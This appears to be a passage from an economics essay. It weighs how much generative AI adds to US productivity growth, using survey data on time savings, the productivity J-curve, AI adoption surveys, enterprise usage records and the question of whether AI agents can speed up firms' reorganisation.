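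As with the light bulb, that gain adds to annual growth only while it is still increasing. The time savings have risen by roughly 0.4 percentage points a year over the whole series, though the quarterly figures in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, show a rise of about half a point between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. Even 0.4 points is twice the Penn Wharton Budget Model's projection for AI's contribution to annual growth, which peaks at 0.2 points in 2032. Either that projection is too low or a good part of the saved time is not becoming output.

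The estimate depends first on workers judging their savings accurately. Dividing 2.2% by 6.3% implies that they get about 35% more done in an hour with generative AI, which is above the 25% from the randomised studies and more than twice the gain in customer support. People may well overestimate how much a tool helps them, but the survey's highest answer is "more than 4 additional hours", so it may also miss some very large savings. The implied gain was about 39% at the start of the series, so the national increase has come from more hours of use. There is no sign yet that better models save more time per hour of use.

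Workers also have to use the saved time productively, which the Korean survey gives some reason to doubt. If they used only half of it productively, the contribution to growth would fall to about 0.2 percentage points a year. The extra work they produce must also not be held up at a later stage, as much of the additional code was before release. A worker who drafts reports twice as fast adds little if the manager who approves them has no more time to read them.

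Other errors lower the estimate. The survey counts everyone's hours equally, but use is more common among higher-paid workers, whose time is worth more. It also leaves out improvements in quality. Even so, the present pace is far below that of the 1995–2004 boom, when US labour productivity grew about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than in the 2010s. For saved time alone to add that much, the savings would have to grow about four times as fast as they have so far, and workers would have to turn all the saved time into output.

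## Do firms still need years to reorganise?

Workers can save time with generative AI within weeks, but firms also need to make complementary investments, which take up staff who could otherwise be making things to sell. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that this hidden investment can make a useful technology look disappointing in official statistics for years.

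### How reorganising lowers measured productivity

Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year. Their firm has five of them spend a year redesigning the work, so output falls to 95. The firm still employs 100 people, so its measured labour productivity falls by 5%. When the redesign is complete, the five return to production and the 100 workers make 110 units a year.

The five workers produced a better way of working, which statisticians mostly leave out of output because the firm never sells it. If they valued it at the five units of output given up to create it, output in the redesign year would be 100 and the later gain would be 10%. Instead, the official figures show a fall of 5% followed by a jump of nearly 16%. They understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later, a pattern called the productivity J-curve.

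The firm in this example recovers its five units within six months. If the redesign took four years, it would give up 20 units and need two years of gains to recover them. But in the model that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, a firm also gives up more and more output as it invests faster. This helps explain why firms can't quickly copy a better-organised competitor.

Company accounts mostly omit this investment, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. When investors value firms with many computers at more than their measured assets, the researchers attribute the excess to the training and redesign that accompanied the computers. By this estimate, US total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. The gap was 11.3% in 2004, according to their 2018 working paper, so it was still widening decades after computers went on sale.

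Estimating firms' hidden investment in AI from their share prices depends on investors being right. Monopoly profits or a bubble would also push a firm's value above that of its assets, so share prices are a doubtful guide during a boom. Weak productivity figures are also ambiguous on their own, since they could result from heavy investment or from a technology that does little.

### The computer's slow payoff

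In a July research note, Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng compared industries to estimate a J-curve for computers and communications equipment (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*). The equipment modestly reduced productivity for the first four years, and its gains became statistically significant only after eight. The effect peaked at roughly 0.6 percentage points in year twelve. Each dollar of hardware needed at least $1.70 of complementary investment, and spending on reorganisation did not rise much until the mid-1990s.

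Lichtenberg counts the same intervals from ChatGPT's release and estimates that gains will begin around 2030 and peak around 2034. These dates may be too early, because counting twelve years from the IBM PC's release would put the computer's peak in 1993, before national productivity growth picked up. Peng's intervals therefore probably start when an industry invests, rather than when the product goes on sale. If so, the gains in an industry that began investing seriously in AI in 2026 would peak around 2038.

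The PC is the strongest counterexample to the argument that fast adoption brings early economic effects. Computers reached workers almost as quickly as generative AI did, yet productivity gains lagged by about fourteen years. If fast adoption were enough, the boom should have come in the 1980s. In Peng's comparison of industries, those that gained most were the ones that invested most in redesigning work, rather than the earliest adopters or the biggest buyers of hardware. They may also have had the most to gain from redesign, so the comparison doesn't prove that redesign caused the whole difference.

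However, Peng gives two other reasons for the computer's lag, and both apply less to generative AI:

- **Hardware prices.** Semiconductors and telecoms equipment stayed expensive throughout the 1980s. A firm that adopts generative AI can use the computers it already owns and rent the rest through a subscription.
- **Networks.** Many uses of the PC, especially the internet, were worth little until enough other people were connected. A chatbot is useful to one person working alone.

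Generative AI is also easier to learn than early PCs were. Support and training made up much of the cost of owning one, while the customer support agents in the previous section needed three hours of training.

How much these differences shorten the lag depends on why firms waited a decade to spend heavily on reorganisation. If they were waiting for cheap equipment and working networks, firms that use AI can start reorganising at once. If managers needed the decade to work out what to change, cheap access to AI will help much less.

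The early signs give little reason to expect firms to reorganise faster this time. Peng finds that investment in AI hardware is rising faster than investment in computers did at the same stage, but that investment in reorganisation is growing more slowly than in the 1990s. The 1990s are a demanding comparison, because firms had by then owned PCs for years. Official statistics may also miss some of the spending. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implies that firms will spend about $280 billion on AI-related software, training and other intangibles in 2026.

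### How far firms have got

Three US surveys from late 2025 seem to disagree wildly about how many firms have adopted AI. They count different things:

| Survey | What it counts | Late 2025 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Firms that use any kind of AI | 18% | About 17% (March 2026) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% | 45% (second quarter of 2026) |
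| Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose employer uses any kind of AI | 78% | None by April 2026 |

A hypothetical economy has one firm of 82 workers and nine firms of two workers each. If only the large firm adopts AI and half its staff use it, then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 41% of workers use it, and 82% of workers are employed by a firm that uses it. The real economy is similarly lopsided. By Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers, and large firms are the most likely to use AI.

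Different definitions of AI widen the gap further. The 78% figure includes older kinds of AI, such as machine learning, and falls to 54% when only language models are counted. Allen adds that the senior managers who answer the Atlanta Fed's survey may feel pressure to say their firms use AI.

The Census figures are also hard to compare over time because the survey question changed. Until November 2025 it covered AI used in "producing goods or services", and by that measure adoption was just under 10% in September. It now covers AI used in any business function, which probably accounts for most of the apparent jump to 18%. The March 2026 figure reported by Baily and colleagues suggests little growth since, although firms had expected adoption to pass 20% in the first half of the year.

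None of these surveys shows whether firms have reorganised. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) provides more detail, using OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version it sells to organisations. The paper studies customers that joined between January 2024 and March 2026. Its analysis of different types of worker covers 1,764 organisations and more than 17 million messages, six months after each organisation adopted the product.

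The volume of use, measured in output tokens (the small pieces of text that a model generates), grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and roughly fourfold among organisations that had adopted by June 2025. Use accelerated in early 2026 among both old and new customers, which suggests that something common to all of them, such as better models, mattered more than each firm's progress in reorganising.

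Early adopters may also have been better prepared to reorganise than other firms. Among US public companies, the median adopter had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for other firms. Adopters had typically built up more spending per employee on research, and also on sales and administration, which is a rough measure of investment in organisation. Outside technology and other research-heavy sectors, however, the link between adoption and sales and administration spending was not statistically significant. If such spending makes reorganisation easier, firms that have yet to adopt may take longer to reorganise.

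Some of OpenAI's business customers use its products much more heavily than others. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) compares the top 10% of business customers, ranked each month by tokens per active user, with customers near the middle. The top 10% generated 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as the middle group in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many in June. Agents probably explain much of this increase, because they generate far more text per request than chatbots do. By June, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, produced 64% of business customers' tokens.

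A better sign of reorganisation is the use of "skills", reusable instructions that let staff give an agent the same task in the same way. Each week, 19% of active users at the heaviest-using firms use them, compared with 3% at typical firms. Most customers therefore seem to be at an early stage, in which individuals use the tool in their own ways.

The records do not show what happened to output. Chatterji and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a company's revenue per employee and how intensively it used ChatGPT. But the revenue figures predate the ChatGPT use, so neither this result nor a strong link could show whether AI raised revenue. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question*, criticises the study for leaving the financial return unclear.

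Forlini also notes that OpenAI paid the two academics among the five authors. Even so, the paper concludes that rapid adoption should "not be equated with immediate productivity transformation", which is cautious for a company that sells the product.

### Does AI explain recent US productivity growth?

US labour productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot, so growth over a full year is a better guide. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts that at 2.1%. Together, the two figures imply an average annual rate of about 1.6% over the previous three quarters. Annual growth of 2.1% is faster than the roughly 1.5% of the 2010s but well below the nearly 3% of 1995–2004.

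Brynjolfsson and Slok were already arguing in early 2026 about whether AI was showing up in national economic statistics. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, published by the St. Louis Fed, Bick and colleagues look for signs of generative AI in the wider economy.

Tsipursky (2026), a business commentator, takes their analysis as a sign that the time workers save is starting to show up in national data, since output has risen while the number of workers has barely changed. But a rise in productivity from any cause would produce the same pattern.

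Productivity is growing about 0.6 percentage points a year faster than in the 2010s, and reported time savings from AI have been rising by roughly 0.4 points a year. AI could explain about two-thirds of the extra growth if workers turned all the saved time into output, and about a third if they turned half of it into output.

That calculation assumes that growth would otherwise have stayed at its 2010s rate, but it might have risen or fallen. Baily and colleagues suggest that the boost from machine learning and other earlier digital technologies may be fading. If so, generative AI would have to replace that boost before growth could speed up.

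The J-curve makes the recent figures harder to interpret. If AI followed the computer's path, it should have been a drag on productivity for most of the period since ChatGPT's release. Growth of 2.1% is compatible with a small drag but shows no sign of a large one. Perhaps the quick gains from chatbots have outweighed the cost of reorganising, or perhaps firms have not yet reorganised enough for the cost to show. Peng's finding about slow investment in reorganisation favours the second explanation. In that case, the recent growth is little guide to how long the larger gains will take.

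### Can AI speed up its own diffusion?

The best reason to expect a shorter lag is that AI can do some of the complementary investment itself. An AI agent can write software, convert old data and draft training material, whereas an electric motor could not design the new factory it needed. OpenAI reports that engineers at the airline Virgin Atlantic use Codex to restructure old code in 30 minutes instead of two weeks. OpenAI chose this example to promote its product, but old software holds back many large firms, so rewriting it faster could matter a great deal.

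The time saved depends on how much of the work agents can do. Suppose a reorganisation takes four years, two spent on software and data and two on agreeing new responsibilities and getting staff to accept them. If agents make the first part ten times faster, the project still takes 2.2 years, because the second part still takes two. Staff may also resist. Lichtenberg cites a survey by the software company WalkMe in which more than 54% of workers had bypassed their employer's AI tools in the past month and done the work by hand.

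New firms can avoid much of this by organising around AI from the start. Kim and Koning, cited by Chatterji and colleagues, found that start-ups built around AI are smaller and have fewer layers of management than comparable firms. But these firms must grow, or force older rivals to change, before they can affect national productivity much.

Anthropic shows how fast a young company can change. Within a few years, AI took over most of its coding, a central part of its work. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, the company reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

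Few other firms are in Anthropic's position. It makes the model, employs experts in using it and has little old software to replace. Its main product is also software, which agents handle unusually well. An AI company can be far ahead of its customers in using agents. Each week, 95% of OpenAI's employees use plugins, which connect agents to a company's data and tools, compared with 9% of active users at typical customers. Anthropic's experience is good evidence that reorganisation need not take a decade, but a poor guide to how long a hospital or an insurer will need. The share of code that Claude writes also does not measure Anthropic's output.

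Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better AI will remove the main obstacles. In a follow-up essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many limits on AI's impact come from laws, institutions and the habits of organisations rather than from the technology. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. They accept that instant access to new AI tools has removed one delay, but think it has probably sped up diffusion only slightly.

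They also argue that earlier technologies have already sped up much of the work that AI now does, so the remaining bottlenecks are often elsewhere. In a lawsuit, for instance, competition between the two sides can cancel the gains. If both use AI to produce more documents, each has more to read and neither is better off.

This reply is strongest where a firm needs permission from a regulator or cooperation from other institutions, and weaker for software, marketing and much office work, where managers can change a process on their own authority. Agents could shorten the lag considerably in such work while hardly affecting it in heavily regulated areas. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.
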